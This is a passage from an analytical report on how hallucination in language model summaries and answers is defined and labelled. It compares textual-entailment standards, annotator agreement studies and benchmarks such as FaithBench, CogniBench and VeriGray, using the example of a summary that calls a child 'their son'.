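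One text in that challenge describes Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent state, and the answer key accepts the conclusion that its national language is Arabic. A text in a later edition describes Boris Becker as a former professional tennis player for Germany, and the key rejects the conclusion that he is a Wimbledon champion. Both conclusions are true (Becker won Wimbledon three times), and both require knowledge from outside the text. The difference seems to be that being an Arab state makes Arabic likely, whereas playing for Germany does little to make a Wimbledon title likely, so a reader who draws the Becker conclusion relies almost entirely on memory.

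Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, objected that the challenge mixed very different kinds of inference. They distinguished entailments, conventional implicatures, which come from the choice of words (as "poor but honest" suggests a contrast), and Grice's conversational implicatures, and wanted to keep all three separate from inferences that need knowledge of the world. They argued, as quoted by Poliak, that language systems "cannot be held responsible for knowledge of what goes on in the world", but that a system that can't handle textual inferences doesn't understand language.

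Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, held that the judgement of ordinary readers was the right standard. His talk abstract *Robust Textual Inference* (2006) describes the task as drawing the conclusions a human would draw from a text, using whatever common sense that requires. The case for this view is largely practical. A company that receives the complaint "My dishwasher leaves the glasses cloudy" needs to know that the customer has installed the machine and can run it. It makes no difference to the company whether that conclusion comes from the meaning of "leaves" or from knowledge of dishwashers.

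Both sides disliked the word "entailment" for this task, and Poliak would also prefer "inference" if the field were starting over. The remaining disagreement was narrower than it looked. In their 2006 reply, *Circumscribing Is Not Excluding*, Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen explained that they wanted test data to show which inferences use world knowledge, and were not trying to ban those inferences.

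That proposal suits hallucination benchmarks well. A grader could record that "their son" depends on assumptions about families, and each user of the benchmark could then decide whether to count it as a failure. RAGTruth partly does this by tagging additions that may be true, but the tag doesn't record what an addition depends on.

It is harder to say where knowledge of language ends and knowledge of the world begins. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) discuss a news story in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wears "a green jacket" in 1963 and collects his sixth in 1986. A model's summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Ding and colleagues treat the fact that Masters winners receive a green jacket as world knowledge, citing an encyclopedia article. A golf fan might reply that "green jacket" is another name for the title, in which case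 the summary is a paraphrase. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that no sharp boundary separates truths of meaning from truths of fact, and the green jacket illustrates this. The distinction can still be useful, because many cases are nowhere near the boundary. For example, nobody could work out a bar's opening hours from the meaning of "happy hour".

### How far ordinary readers agree

Manning's standard depends on readers agreeing with one another, and he later helped to test whether they do. In *Did It Happen?*, De Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012) took 642 sentences from FactBank, a collection of news reports. FactBank's annotators had judged from the wording alone whether a sentence presents an event as real. De Marneffe and her colleagues instead recruited people online, asked ten of them about each sentence, and encouraged them to read naturally and use what they knew.

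The two approaches can give different answers, as with the invented sentence "United Widget said that its chairman resigned". The word "said" does not establish that the chairman resigned, since people can say false things. A reader who finds the sentence in a major newspaper will still conclude that the chairman resigned. If the company had said that its profits were up, the reader might be less sure.

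The study measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.81 for FactBank's annotators and 0.53 for the online readers. Part of the disagreement was about degrees of confidence, such as "certain" versus "probable". When de Marneffe and colleagues merged these degrees and kept only "happened", "did not happen" and "unknown", the readers' kappa rose to 0.66. The comparison with FactBank is also unfair to the online readers, because the sample included every event that FactBank's training portion marked as probable or possible, and these are harder to judge than plain statements.

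Readers agreed well on which events certainly did not happen according to a sentence (kappa 0.80), but poorly on which were "unknown" (0.25). Their judgments are therefore more reliable for a benchmark that looks for contradictions than for one that has to separate implied statements from unsupported ones. The exact figures may not carry over to whole documents, since the readers saw one sentence at a time.

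De Marneffe and colleagues proposed recording the spread of judgements instead of forcing a single label. If seven of ten readers accepted "their son", the record would be 70%. A benchmark would still need a cut-off to turn that number into a pass or fail, but users could see how close the case was.

### The generic hearer

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023), Hannah Rashkin and colleagues adapted the reader standard to language model output. Their framework, Attributable to Identified Sources, tests whether a source supports a statement. Evaluators first check that they can understand the statement in context, then consider whether a "generic hearer" would affirm, at a chosen level of confidence, that the statement is true "according to" the source.

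The wording of this test affects the result. "Judging by the chat, Johnny is their son" sounds fine, but "According to the chat, Johnny is their son" sounds slightly wrong, because "according to" suggests that someone in the chat said so. The framework also leaves its users to set the level of confidence, so it needs a cut-off, like any other loose standard.

Ding and colleagues object that the generic hearer is an idealisation. Real annotators differ in culture and expertise, so a golfer will approve the sentence about the Masters and someone who has never watched golf may not. Their benchmark gives such cases a separate label.

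Another solution, from Korman and colleagues, is to define textual entailment relative to a group of readers. "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" for chemists, who know that the name and the formula refer to the same compound, but not for most other people. "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails that he is from New Zealand for readers who know where Tauranga is. This seems right, and it makes the standard more transparent, because benchmark designers have to state whom the summaries are for.

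Members of a chosen group can still disagree. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter (2025) describes a basketball report containing the sentence "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage." Readers who had the same statistics disagreed about whether this was a hallucination, because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two.

A benchmark could instead rely on specialists. A comment under Reiter's post shows why this might help. If a medical record lists type 1 diabetes, a summary can reasonably describe the patient as dependent on insulin. If the record lists type 2, the same addition is a hallucination unless something else in the record supports it. A grader without medical training could easily treat the two cases alike.

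*Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) defines a hallucination as a statement without qualifying language that a suitably competent human expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. The definition excludes hedged inferences such as "presumably their son". But "unverified" covers any statement that cites no source, or cites one that doesn't corroborate it, so a correct answer could count as a hallucination because it lacks a citation.

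Expertise also doesn't reveal hidden context. A sports historian has no special knowledge of which Giants team the asker meant.

### Why a high probability is not enough

The standard definition of textual entailment refers to what a typical reader would infer. NIST, the American standards institute, still used this definition in its *RTE5 Pilot Guidelines* for the challenge it ran in 2009. Korman and colleagues show that the definition excludes some good inferences. For example, a reader of "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" could safely conclude that Charles does not have an extreme fear of bathing, but hardly any reader would think of this. Korman and colleagues therefore replace "would infer" with "would be justified in inferring". The change matters for language models because they may produce a sound inference that had not occurred to the annotator.

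Their next example is a problem for any cut-off stated as a probability. John enters a raffle with a million tickets. He almost certainly lost, but the text leaves open who won. A benchmark that accepted every statement with a probability of at least 95%, or even 99.99%, would accept "John lost the raffle". Korman and colleagues conclude that the reader must be justified in inferring the statement itself, not merely that it is probably true.

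This may not justify "their son". The details of the chat are evidence about these particular people, so the inference seems better than a bet on a raffle. But that evidence is partly statistical, since it depends on how often adults who share a kindergarten run are the child's parents. Someone could reasonably hold that the chat leaves open whether the boy is their son, just as the raffle text leaves its outcome open. Guessing that the Giants question is about baseball only because more people ask about baseball is closer to the raffle bet.

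Hedging would avoid much of the difficulty, since "John almost certainly lost" and "Johnny is probably their son" are both fair conclusions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) accordingly defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, but found that only 35% of recent papers on the subject do the same. GPT-4's summary was confident, but the chat doesn't show whether it was incorrect, so it is unclear whether "their son" is a hallucination under this definition.

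### Definitions based on logic

In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, Kees van Deemter (2024) criticised existing definitions as unclear. He examined how researchers classify hallucinations and omissions in the output of programs that turn data into text, and proposed a synthesis based on logical consequence. In his scheme, an output can add information to its input, leave out information from it, do both, or contradict it. The scheme covers hallucination and omission together, including texts that have both faults. He acknowledged that some limitations apply to all current thinking about hallucination, including his own.

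Van Deemter's scheme has the same weakness as the split between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. It can identify a contradiction, but it puts "their son" in the same class as the invented name "Nigel Goldsmith".

A grader could accept a statement if it follows from the source *S* together with background knowledge *B*. But every statement follows from *S* and some *B*, since *B* could contain the statement itself. If *B* included "The candidate is called Nigel", for example, the grader would accept the invented name. The definition therefore doesn't rule out any statement until someone decides what belongs in *B*. Restricting *B* to true general facts would rule out some reasonable inferences, such as that two adults who share a kindergarten run are the child's parents, because this isn't always true. Logic makes the disagreement between Manning and Zaenen's group easier to state but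 doesn't settle it.

Some statements pass a logical test but still leave the reader with a false belief. Reiter gives the example of a basketball summary that credits Marc Gasol with leading the Grizzlies with 18 points and continues, "Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Each claim is true on its own, so a benchmark that splits a text into single claims would probably find nothing wrong. Reiter would count the statement about Thomas as a hallucination because it leads readers to believe that he played for the Grizzlies. The reader standard thus makes a benchmark stricter about some statements and more lenient about others. If readers may use ordinary expectations to infer "their son" from the chat, a grader should also apply those expectations when reading what a model writes.

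*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* proposes that anyone claiming a hallucination should first specify the reference world used to judge the output, the inputs visible to the model, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Specifying these would settle whether "Paris" counts as an error in the Olympics example.

The chat and the Giants question are harder cases. In the chat, even if the reference world is Johnny's actual family, the grader can't observe that family. In the Giants question, a model might give a correct date for the wrong team. To count that answer as an error, the benchmark has to add the asker's intention to the reference world, even though the visible inputs don't include it.

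### What a comparison of scores can identify

Researchers can estimate how often each cause of failure occurs by changing the benchmark's questions, even if a grader can't tell why a particular answer failed. The calculation below is an illustration, not a result from the literature.

Take a set of underspecified questions with an answer key, and write a fully specified twin for each, such as "When did the New York Giants football team last go to the playoffs?" Let *m* be the chance that a model misreads a question. If it reads the words correctly, let *q* be the chance that the reading it chooses is the one the key assumes. Let *a* be the chance that it knows the answer to the question it has settled on. It then answers underspecified questions correctly at a rate of

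(1 − *m*)*qa*.

The twin leaves no reading to choose, so *q* drops out and the rate is

(1 − *m*)*a*.

A third version of the question is fully specified and supplies the necessary fact in the prompt. The model no longer has to know that fact, so it can fail only by misreading, and its failure rate is 1 − *m*. The table compares three imaginary models.

| | *m* | *q* | *a* | Underspecified | Fully specified | Fact supplied |
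|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 70% | 70% | 100% |

The three models can't be told apart on the underspecified questions alone. Model A misreads 30% of these questions, model B understands them all but often chooses a different reading from the answer key's, and model C doesn't know enough. No amount of extra data of the same type would help, because the score depends only on the product (1 − *m*)*qa*.

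Dividing the underspecified score by the fully specified score gives *q*, which is 1 for models A and C and 0.7 for model B. These two scores can't separate misreading from ignorance, so they don't distinguish A from C. The third score makes this possible. Subtracting it from 1 gives *m*, and dividing the fully specified score by the third score gives *a*. A more realistic model might have *m* = 0.1, *q* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.9, and its three scores would be 72.9%, 81% and 90%. Of every 100 underspecified questions, it would misread 10, choose the wrong reading for 9 and lack the answer to about 8.

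Adding a fact to an ambiguous question can also clarify what the question means. Suppose an experimenter adds the football team's last playoff season to the original, underspecified Giants question. This supplies the answer but also reveals that the question is about football. If the model's score rises, the experimenter can't tell whether it needed the knowledge or the hint. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* found that most papers neither separate hallucination from uncertainty nor vary the prompt before turning to external knowledge, which makes this confusion hard to rule out.

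The formulas also depend on several assumptions. One is that the model misreads both forms of the question equally often, but a longer, more precise question might be harder to read. If model B misread 10% of the twins and none of the originals, it would score 70% on the originals and 90% on the twins, and the estimate of *q* would be 0.78 instead of 0.7. Another assumption is that *a* is the same for both forms, but the added detail could help a model recall the answer.

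Another assumption is that the model never matches the key by luck. If both Giants teams last reached the playoffs in the same year, a model could choose the wrong team and still be marked correct. If this happened for a fifth of model B's mismatched readings, its score on underspecified questions would be 76%, and the estimate of *q* would again be too high.

The model must also answer every question. If model B asked for clarification on 40% of the underspecified questions, chosen at random, it would answer 42% of the whole set correctly. Dividing that by its score on the twins would put *q* at 0.42, even though its choice of readings had not changed. Counting only the questions it attempts restores 0.7 in this example. But a sensible model would ask for clarification on the questions it found hardest, so *q* measured on the rest would be higher than *q* over the whole set.

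Finally, the results are averages. If *m*, *q* and *a* vary between questions, the ratio gives more weight to *q* on the questions that the model reads correctly and can answer. A pair of answers also can't show with certainty why a model failed a particular question. A model that fails the original Giants question and passes its twin may have chosen baseball in the original, or it may have misread one question and not the other.

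### When a mismatch is not a mistake

A value of *q* below 1 does not necessarily mean the model is at fault. Suppose that 70% of the people who ask the Giants question mean the baseball team and 30% mean the football team, and that the answer key records what each person meant. A model that sees only the question does best by always choosing baseball, which gives *q* = 0.7. If it instead chose baseball 70% of the time and football 30% of the time, its match rate would be lower, at 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. In general, if a share *p* of askers intend the most common reading, no method that chooses a single reading from the words alone can match more than *p* of them on average.

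Model B may therefore be guessing as well as anyone could. But if 95% of askers meant the same team, a *q* of 0.7 would show poor judgement. The paired scores are the same in both cases, so a benchmark needs separate evidence about what askers mean. The theory of Kalai and colleagues leaves out this "latent context".

The result also depends on what the answer key records. If the key always records the most common reading, a model that always chooses that reading gets *q* = 1, even though it misunderstands 30% of real users. If the key records what each user meant and a model matches it well over 70% of the time, the model must have had other information. This could be a legitimate clue, such as the user's location, or test questions and answers that leaked into its training data.

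The 70% limit applies only to replies that answer only one reading of the question. A model that gave each team's last playoff season, labelled by team, would answer every asker's question.

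## How human annotators label inferences the source does not state

The reader standard assumes that people who read a text carefully will mostly draw the same conclusions from it. De Marneffe and colleagues found only moderate agreement, but with ten readers per sentence it is hard to tell a real split in opinion from careless answers. For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 500 pairs of short sentences from five existing datasets and asked 50 people online to rate how likely the second sentence of each pair was to be true, given the first, on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After discarding unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

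If the disagreement were only noise, the ratings for each sentence pair would gather around a single value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted two statistical models to each pair's ratings, one with a single cluster and one that could have several, and checked which better predicted ten held-back ratings. Most pairs had one cluster, but in 20% of them a second cluster accounted for more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra clusters tended to help predict the held-back ratings. In one pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it with force. Averaging their ratings would give a middle value that few people chose.

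In a smaller follow-up, raters disagreed more when they saw more context. The average variance of their ratings was 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for the sentences containing them, and 0.56 for a whole paragraph. Raters who saw only the words mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. Of those who read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some decided that it ruled out picnicking and others did not. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory, partly because longer texts take more effort to read. But it suggests that annotators who see a whole document have more material from which to draw different conclusions.

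Four later studies gave unstated inferences labels of their own, instead of making annotators choose between supported and unsupported.

### Circumstantial inferences in dialogue summaries

The chat between Greg and Betsy comes from the first of these studies, in which Ferracane and colleagues hired two linguists to check summaries of everyday conversations. GPT-4 wrote some of the summaries, and Alpaca-13B, a much smaller model, wrote the others. The linguists marked the shortest stretch of words that misrepresented a conversation or added something it didn't support. Their instructions exempted common knowledge and logical inferences, but not additions that rely on "external facts or deductions". Logical inferences are hard to distinguish from deductions, and the linguists did not always mark the same words. Their agreement was 66.94% on the F1 measure, which is 100% when two people mark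 the same words and 0 when their markings never overlap.

About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one inconsistency. One author, also a linguist, then sorted the marked errors by type. About 38% of the errors in the two language models' summaries were circumstantial inferences like "their son". For BART, an older model trained specifically to summarise, the share was 1%. More than half of BART's errors were logical, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced "not", compared with 17% of the language models' errors.

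These are shares of errors, so a model that made fewer logical errors would have a larger share of inferences even if it drew no more of them than BART. A drop in other errors can't explain a rise from 1% to 38%, however, because the total number of errors did not fall nearly far enough, and Alpaca's summaries contained inconsistencies more often than BART's.

A more serious problem is that different people marked the two sets of errors. The markings for BART came from earlier datasets with their own instructions, and if those annotators let reasonable inferences pass, the 1% figure is too low. Only one person assigned the categories, so nobody knows whether a second linguist would have sorted the errors the same way.

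The inferences in this category also vary widely in strength. In another chat, Peyton complains that Cameron hasn't brought a video game, and Cameron answers, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. Ferracane and colleagues find this plausible because a parent might call a child "honey". But the same word suggests a couple in Greg and Betsy's chat, and Peyton could easily be Cameron's partner. The evidence for "their son" is stronger, yet both inferences get the same label. Ferracane and colleagues do note that inferring from a conversation about blood sugar that a patient has diabetes is riskier than guessing at a family relationship.

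They also tested whether programs could find the errors. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries a program catches and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. Four standard metrics scored between 40% and 50% on the language models' summaries. ChatGPT, asked directly whether a summary was consistent, scored 73% on the older systems' summaries but only 60% on the language models'. The best method used a separate prompt for each type of error, including circumstantial inference, and scored 76% on the older systems' summaries and 70% on the language models'. It was much worse at finding the exact words that were wrong. On the language models' summaries, its F1 score against the linguists' markings was 33%, about half the linguists' agreement with each other.

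In that method's second step, ChatGPT rates the support for each suspect phrase from 1 to 5, and any score below 5 counts as an error. Ferracane and colleagues wanted this step to avoid counting phrases that need only common sense as errors. But a 5 means that the conversation fully supports the phrase, so "their son" would pass only if ChatGPT gave a 5 to an inference without direct evidence.

### Benign and questionable additions

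*FaithBench* (2024), by Forrest Bao, Miaoran Li and colleagues, covers summaries of short articles. The version described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) has 75 articles, each summarized by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Annotators marked suspect phrases and labeled each one "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable". Unwanted phrases are contradictions or unsupported additions. Benign phrases are additions that a reader would accept or even welcome, because common sense, reasoning or general knowledge supports them. Phrases are questionable when the "classification may differ depending on whom you ask". A summary with no marked phrases is consistent.

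The benign label is meant to separate reasonable additions from bad ones, but annotators found it hard to apply. Their agreement score fell from 0.748 with the coarsest set of labels to 0.679 with a finer set and 0.58 with the finest. Some decline was likely, because two people who agree that a phrase isn't in the article can still disagree about whether readers would mind. *FaithBench* acknowledges low agreement on both grey-area labels and the need for a better taxonomy.

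The grey area is large enough to affect the results. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *FaithBench*, gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported. They counted 396 of the 750 summaries as unwanted, 67 as questionable, 84 as benign and 203 as consistent. The hallucination rate is therefore 53% if only unwanted summaries count and 73% if all three labels do. The ranking of models changes too, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fourth of the ten if only unwanted hallucinations count and seventh if benign ones also count. A newspaper that wants nothing in a summary beyond the article would use the second ranking, while a reader who likes a little background might prefer the first.

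Neither rate describes ordinary articles, because Bao and colleagues picked articles on whose summaries automatic hallucination detectors often disagreed. This is a sensible way to collect hard cases, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are. In the original test, which grouped benign with consistent and questionable with unwanted, the detectors scored around 50%, no better than guessing. Part of that failure comes from the selection, because some of the same detectors were used to choose the articles.

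Tamber and colleagues retested the language model judges without the benign and questionable summaries. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached a balanced accuracy of 68.8% with an ordinary prompt, and 84.0% when the prompt also included the other nine models' annotated summaries of the same article. The researchers then asked it to identify benign summaries too. It recognised only 10 of the 84, labelling 51 consistent and 23 unwanted. The annotators had given a different label to 35 of the 45 summaries it called benign.

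The judge was given examples of the label, so a lack of instruction is probably not the whole explanation. Tamber and colleagues suggest that disagreement among the annotators may account for part of the judge's errors overall, and they report finding some mistaken labels. They decided to use the judge only to classify summaries as consistent or inconsistent. In that test, it marked 34 of the 84 benign summaries as inconsistent, so reasonable additions counted against a model about 40% of the time.

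### Tests from the law of evidence

In *CogniBench*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked to the law for clearer tests. A witness who walked through the rain can give direct evidence that it rained. A witness who saw people on a train with wet umbrellas can give only circumstantial evidence, and a court has to decide whether rain is a fair conclusion. They treat a model's inferences the way a court treats circumstantial evidence.

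In one annotation scheme, annotators first decide whether a sentence is factual or cognitive. A factual sentence makes a claim that they can compare directly with the source, and they label it faithful or invented. A cognitive sentence infers, explains or evaluates something, and they put it through up to three tests in order, stopping at the first one it fails. It is rational if it is plausible, grounded if the source supports it at least indirectly, and unequivocal if it is the only reasonable conclusion. The third test comes from a 2016 Supreme Court of Canada decision about proving guilt by circumstantial evidence.

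| Label | Tests passed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | None | A Tube station has a "modern and minimalist" design (the source gives its architect and dates) |
| Speculative | Rational | A hockey team's success attracts top players |
| Reliable | Rational and grounded | A road that serves several towns is "important" |
| Unequivocal | All three | A liquor store's age limit helps keep underage customers from its products |

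Tang and colleagues think that the rational test is enough for a fictional character, that a general assistant should also pass the grounded test, and that a medical or legal system should pass all three. Separate tests let the standard vary by use, which is an advantage over a single verdict. The law also varies its standard of proof. Civil courts commonly decide on the balance of probabilities, while criminal courts require much stronger proof.

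The human-labelled dataset contains 2,516 sentences from 179 conversations about Wikipedia articles, most of them generated by GPT-4. Two annotators reviewed each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. Tang and colleagues compared their sequence of tests with asking annotators to choose one of the labels directly. Agreement was 96.19% with the sequence and 91.51% without it. Annotators also sent the researchers fewer queries with the sequence, 13 per 500 statements instead of 25. The final labels were the same in both cases. Together, these results suggest that a fixed order of simple questions makes annotators more consistent.

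Annotators labelled 13.9% of the factual sentences as invented, and 2.6% of the cognitive sentences as misleading and 62.2% as speculative. Tang and colleagues count both misleading and speculative sentences as hallucinations, which gives a rate of 64.8% for cognitive sentences, and they conclude that models hallucinate over four times as often in these as in factual ones. But the annotators considered nearly all of the sentences in that 64.8% plausible. Using the rational test as the cut-off would lower the rate to 2.6% and make cognitive sentences look more faithful than factual ones. The rate would be higher than 64.8% under the unequivocal test, which Tang and colleagues recommend for doctors and judges.

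The headline rate therefore depends on how annotators apply the grounded test, and the published examples raise doubts about how they do so. Under the instructions, a sentence passes if it "aligns with indirect evidence". The source for the hockey example says the team has won eight national championships and is the best known at its university, which seems like decent indirect evidence that good players want to join. The annotators failed the sentence because the source has no "direct evidence" that success attracts talent, although the test is meant to assess inferences without direct evidence.

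The strictest label can also be disputed. One source reports that critics found parts of a video game predictable and dated, and the response adds that this affected players' overall experience. The annotators labeled that inference unequivocal because they reasoned that dated gameplay inevitably affects the experience, though someone who enjoys old games might disagree.

For detection, Tang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The table shows some of the results.

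| Method | Factual hallucinations | Cognitive hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on RAGTruth | 45.3 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 46.8 | 66.0 |
| CogniDet, a small model trained for this task | 64.4 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4 with examples and five votes | 82.5 | 81.9 |

The detector trained on RAGTruth clearly fails to carry over to cognitive statements. The other scores in the last column are less impressive than they look. Because 64.8% of cognitive statements count as hallucinations, a program that flagged all of them would score about 79 if the sentences were of similar length, and only the last method beats that. It gives GPT-4 worked examples of correct and incorrect labels, which Tang and colleagues chose after studying the model's typical mistakes. One such mistake was flagging conclusions that the source justified, such as the one about the liquor store.

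Tang and colleagues used the same method to automatically label the output of five models, including GPT-4. The method labeled 60.1% of GPT-4's cognitive statements and 79.9% of Gemini 1.0 Pro's as hallucinations. These figures also depend on the cut-off.

### Sentences that depend on outside knowledge

Ding and colleagues, who discuss the golfer's green jacket, wanted labels that depend less on annotators' impressions, so they defined the labels with logic. Let *D* be the source document, *E* outside knowledge of the world, and *s* a sentence in the summary, with ⊨ meaning "entails". The table shows each label's share of their whole benchmark, VeriGray. It omits the few sentences that state no facts, so the shares don't add up to 100%.

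| Label | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, explicitly or implicitly | *D* ⊨ *s* | 74% |
| Contradicting | *D* ⊨ not *s* | about 3% |
| Out-Dependent | *D* alone does not entail *s*, but *D* and *E* together do | 9% |
| Fabricated | *D* entails neither *s* nor its opposite, and *D* and *E* together do not entail *s* | 12% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings get different labels | under 1% |

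Knowledge of language, including how people normally use it, counts as part of *D*. The inference from "most of the passengers survived" to "some died" would therefore probably be supported, even though it doesn't strictly follow. If the document quotes a named source, the summary may also repeat the content of the quotation as fact, though that doesn't strictly follow either. For example, a summary of "United Widget said that its chairman resigned" could state that he resigned.

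The benchmark has 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. Ding and colleagues took articles and summaries, but not labels, from *FaithBench* and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI labelled the sentences. They had to cite a reliable web page for every Out-Dependent sentence, so others can check the source. They had to give evidence from the document and explain their reasoning for unfaithful sentences.

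About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful (contradicting or fabricated), compared with 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, and 32% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest share of sentences in the two uncertain categories, Out-Dependent and Ambiguous, at 16% each. A benchmark that counted these as hallucinations would put GPT-5's rate at about 22%. GPT-5 is the newest model in any of the four studies, so the rates may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. But the difference between 6% and 22% comes from the labelling rule, and the same problem will arise with any model that adds background knowledge.

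Ding and colleagues criticise *FaithBench* for defining its grey-area labels too vaguely to apply consistently. In one of their examples, an article about a Booker Prize shortlist mentions that it is the prize's 46th year, and a summary dates the shortlist to 2014. The *FaithBench* annotators all accepted this as consistent, but Ding and colleagues label it Out-Dependent because a reader needs outside knowledge to work out the year. In another example, a plant suffers "another explosion" in July 2013, and a summary calls this the plant's last explosion. Two of three annotators labelled the sentence questionable. Ding and colleagues again choose Out-Dependent, because only outside sources can show whether there was a later explosion. Their label has the advantage of showing what kind of information is missing.

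Their third example is less convincing. An article reports Turkey's claim that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary says the jet ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace. All the *FaithBench* annotators labelled this unwanted. Ding and colleagues call the article's sentence ambiguous, because "its" could refer to different countries. But the sentence reports Turkey's claim, so most readers would take "its" to mean Turkey's. The annotators seem to have been right, and the more careful scheme led Ding and colleagues to treat a clear misreading as ambiguous.

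When the detection tests included only the clear cases, GPT-5 with retrieved web pages did best, with a balanced accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.5% without the pages. Smaller models trained to detect hallucinations scored between 53% and 66%. On the full set of labels, every language model missed most of the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences. The models usually labeled Out-Dependent sentences as supported, perhaps because they failed to detect their own use of knowledge from outside the document. With retrieval, GPT-5 was more precise when it labeled sentences Out-Dependent, but it found no more of them, even though it could search the same pages the annotators had saved.

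Ding and colleagues found a practical use for the distinction between explicit and implicit support. GPT-5 with retrieval labels more than 60% of the text as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of those sentences are hallucinated. A user can accept those sentences and check only the rest.

### How each scheme would label "their son"

The table applies the four sets of definitions to GPT-4's "their son" and to the invented misreading in which Betsy agrees to collect Johnny. Only the first label for "their son" was published. The others are this report's reading of the definitions, and the studies' annotators might decide differently.

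| Scheme | "Their son" | "Betsy agrees to collect Johnny" |
|---|---|---|
| Ferracane and colleagues | Circumstantial inference | Logical error |
| *FaithBench* | Benign, possibly questionable | Unwanted |
| Tang and colleagues | Reliable if cognitive, invented if factual | Invented |
| Ding and colleagues | Fabricated | Contradicting |

All four schemes reject the misreading and distinguish it from "their son", at least if annotators for Tang and colleagues label "their son" as cognitive. The schemes differ in how seriously they treat the inference.

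In *FaithBench*, "benign" seems the right label for "their son", because common sense supports the phrase and most readers of a summary would accept it. Annotators who were uneasy about it could choose "questionable" instead. That choice would decide whether the summary passed, because the original test of detectors grouped benign phrases with consistent ones and questionable phrases with unwanted ones.

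Under Tang and colleagues' scheme, the label for "Johnny is their son" depends on whether the annotator first classes the sentence as factual or cognitive. It looks factual, since it makes a claim about particular people and expresses no opinion. The chat doesn't contain that fact, so the sentence would be labelled invented, like the misreading. But an annotator could also call it cognitive, because it requires an inference from indirect evidence. It would then pass the rational test and probably the grounded one, but fail the unequivocal test, since Johnny could be a nephew. That would make it reliable, which is good enough for an assistant. An annotator as strict as the one who assessed the hockey team would label it speculative.

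Under Ding and colleagues' definitions, "their son" appears to be fabricated. The chat and general knowledge about families make it likely that Johnny is Greg and Betsy's son, but they don't entail it, and Out-Dependent requires entailment. Including ordinary language use in *D* probably doesn't change this, because Greg and Betsy both know who Johnny is, so neither is trying to convey it to the other. In their prompt for language model judges, Ding and colleagues also recommend the fabricated label for any sentence that is stronger or more certain than the document, which leads to the same result.

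This puts "their son" in the same class as "Nigel Goldsmith" and even as statements that outside knowledge shows to be false. The label also depends on how well known the people are. If Greg and Betsy were celebrities and an encyclopedia listed Johnny as their child, an annotator could cite the page and label the same words Out-Dependent, even if GPT-4 had drawn the same inference from the same chat. Out-Dependent is therefore a good label for background facts such as the green jacket, but it doesn't identify reasonable inferences about private people, whose family relationships nobody has published.

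### Whether finer labels remove disagreement

Annotator agreement fell in *FaithBench* as the labels became finer, while Tang and colleagues raised it by putting the decisions in order. The figures come from different texts and measures, so they can't establish which scheme is better. A simple explanation consistent with both results is that people agree more when each question is narrow. For example, "Can you find a web page that confirms it?" is much narrower than "Would a reader welcome this?"

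Annotators can still face hard decisions when the questions they are asked are narrow. Tang and colleagues' annotators no longer have to weigh everything at once, but they must decide whether a sentence is factual or cognitive. Ding and colleagues replaced the "generic hearer" with entailment, and their annotators must decide what counts as knowledge of language and whether a pronoun really has two readings. The airspace example shows that such decisions can produce disagreement about a sentence on which the earlier annotators had all agreed.

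Another option is to rule out inferences by instruction. *AgenticSum* (2026), a paper on summarizing clinical records, includes a prompt that tells a language model to reject any statement requiring inference, clinical reasoning or medical knowledge, and to accept only what the record states explicitly and unambiguously. "Their son" would fail this test, with little room for dispute. But the rule also rejects conclusions that are certain. If a record prescribes 5 mg of a drug twice a day, giving the daily dose as 10 mg requires a small inference. A hospital may accept this strictness because a wrong addition to a patient's summary could do real harm, but it seems excessive for a summary of a family chat.

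Even when annotators disagree, finer labels let users of a benchmark apply their own cut-off afterwards, as with the rate of 2.6% for CogniBench. The reliability of a recalculated rate still depends on the quality of the labels.

### What agreement does not prove

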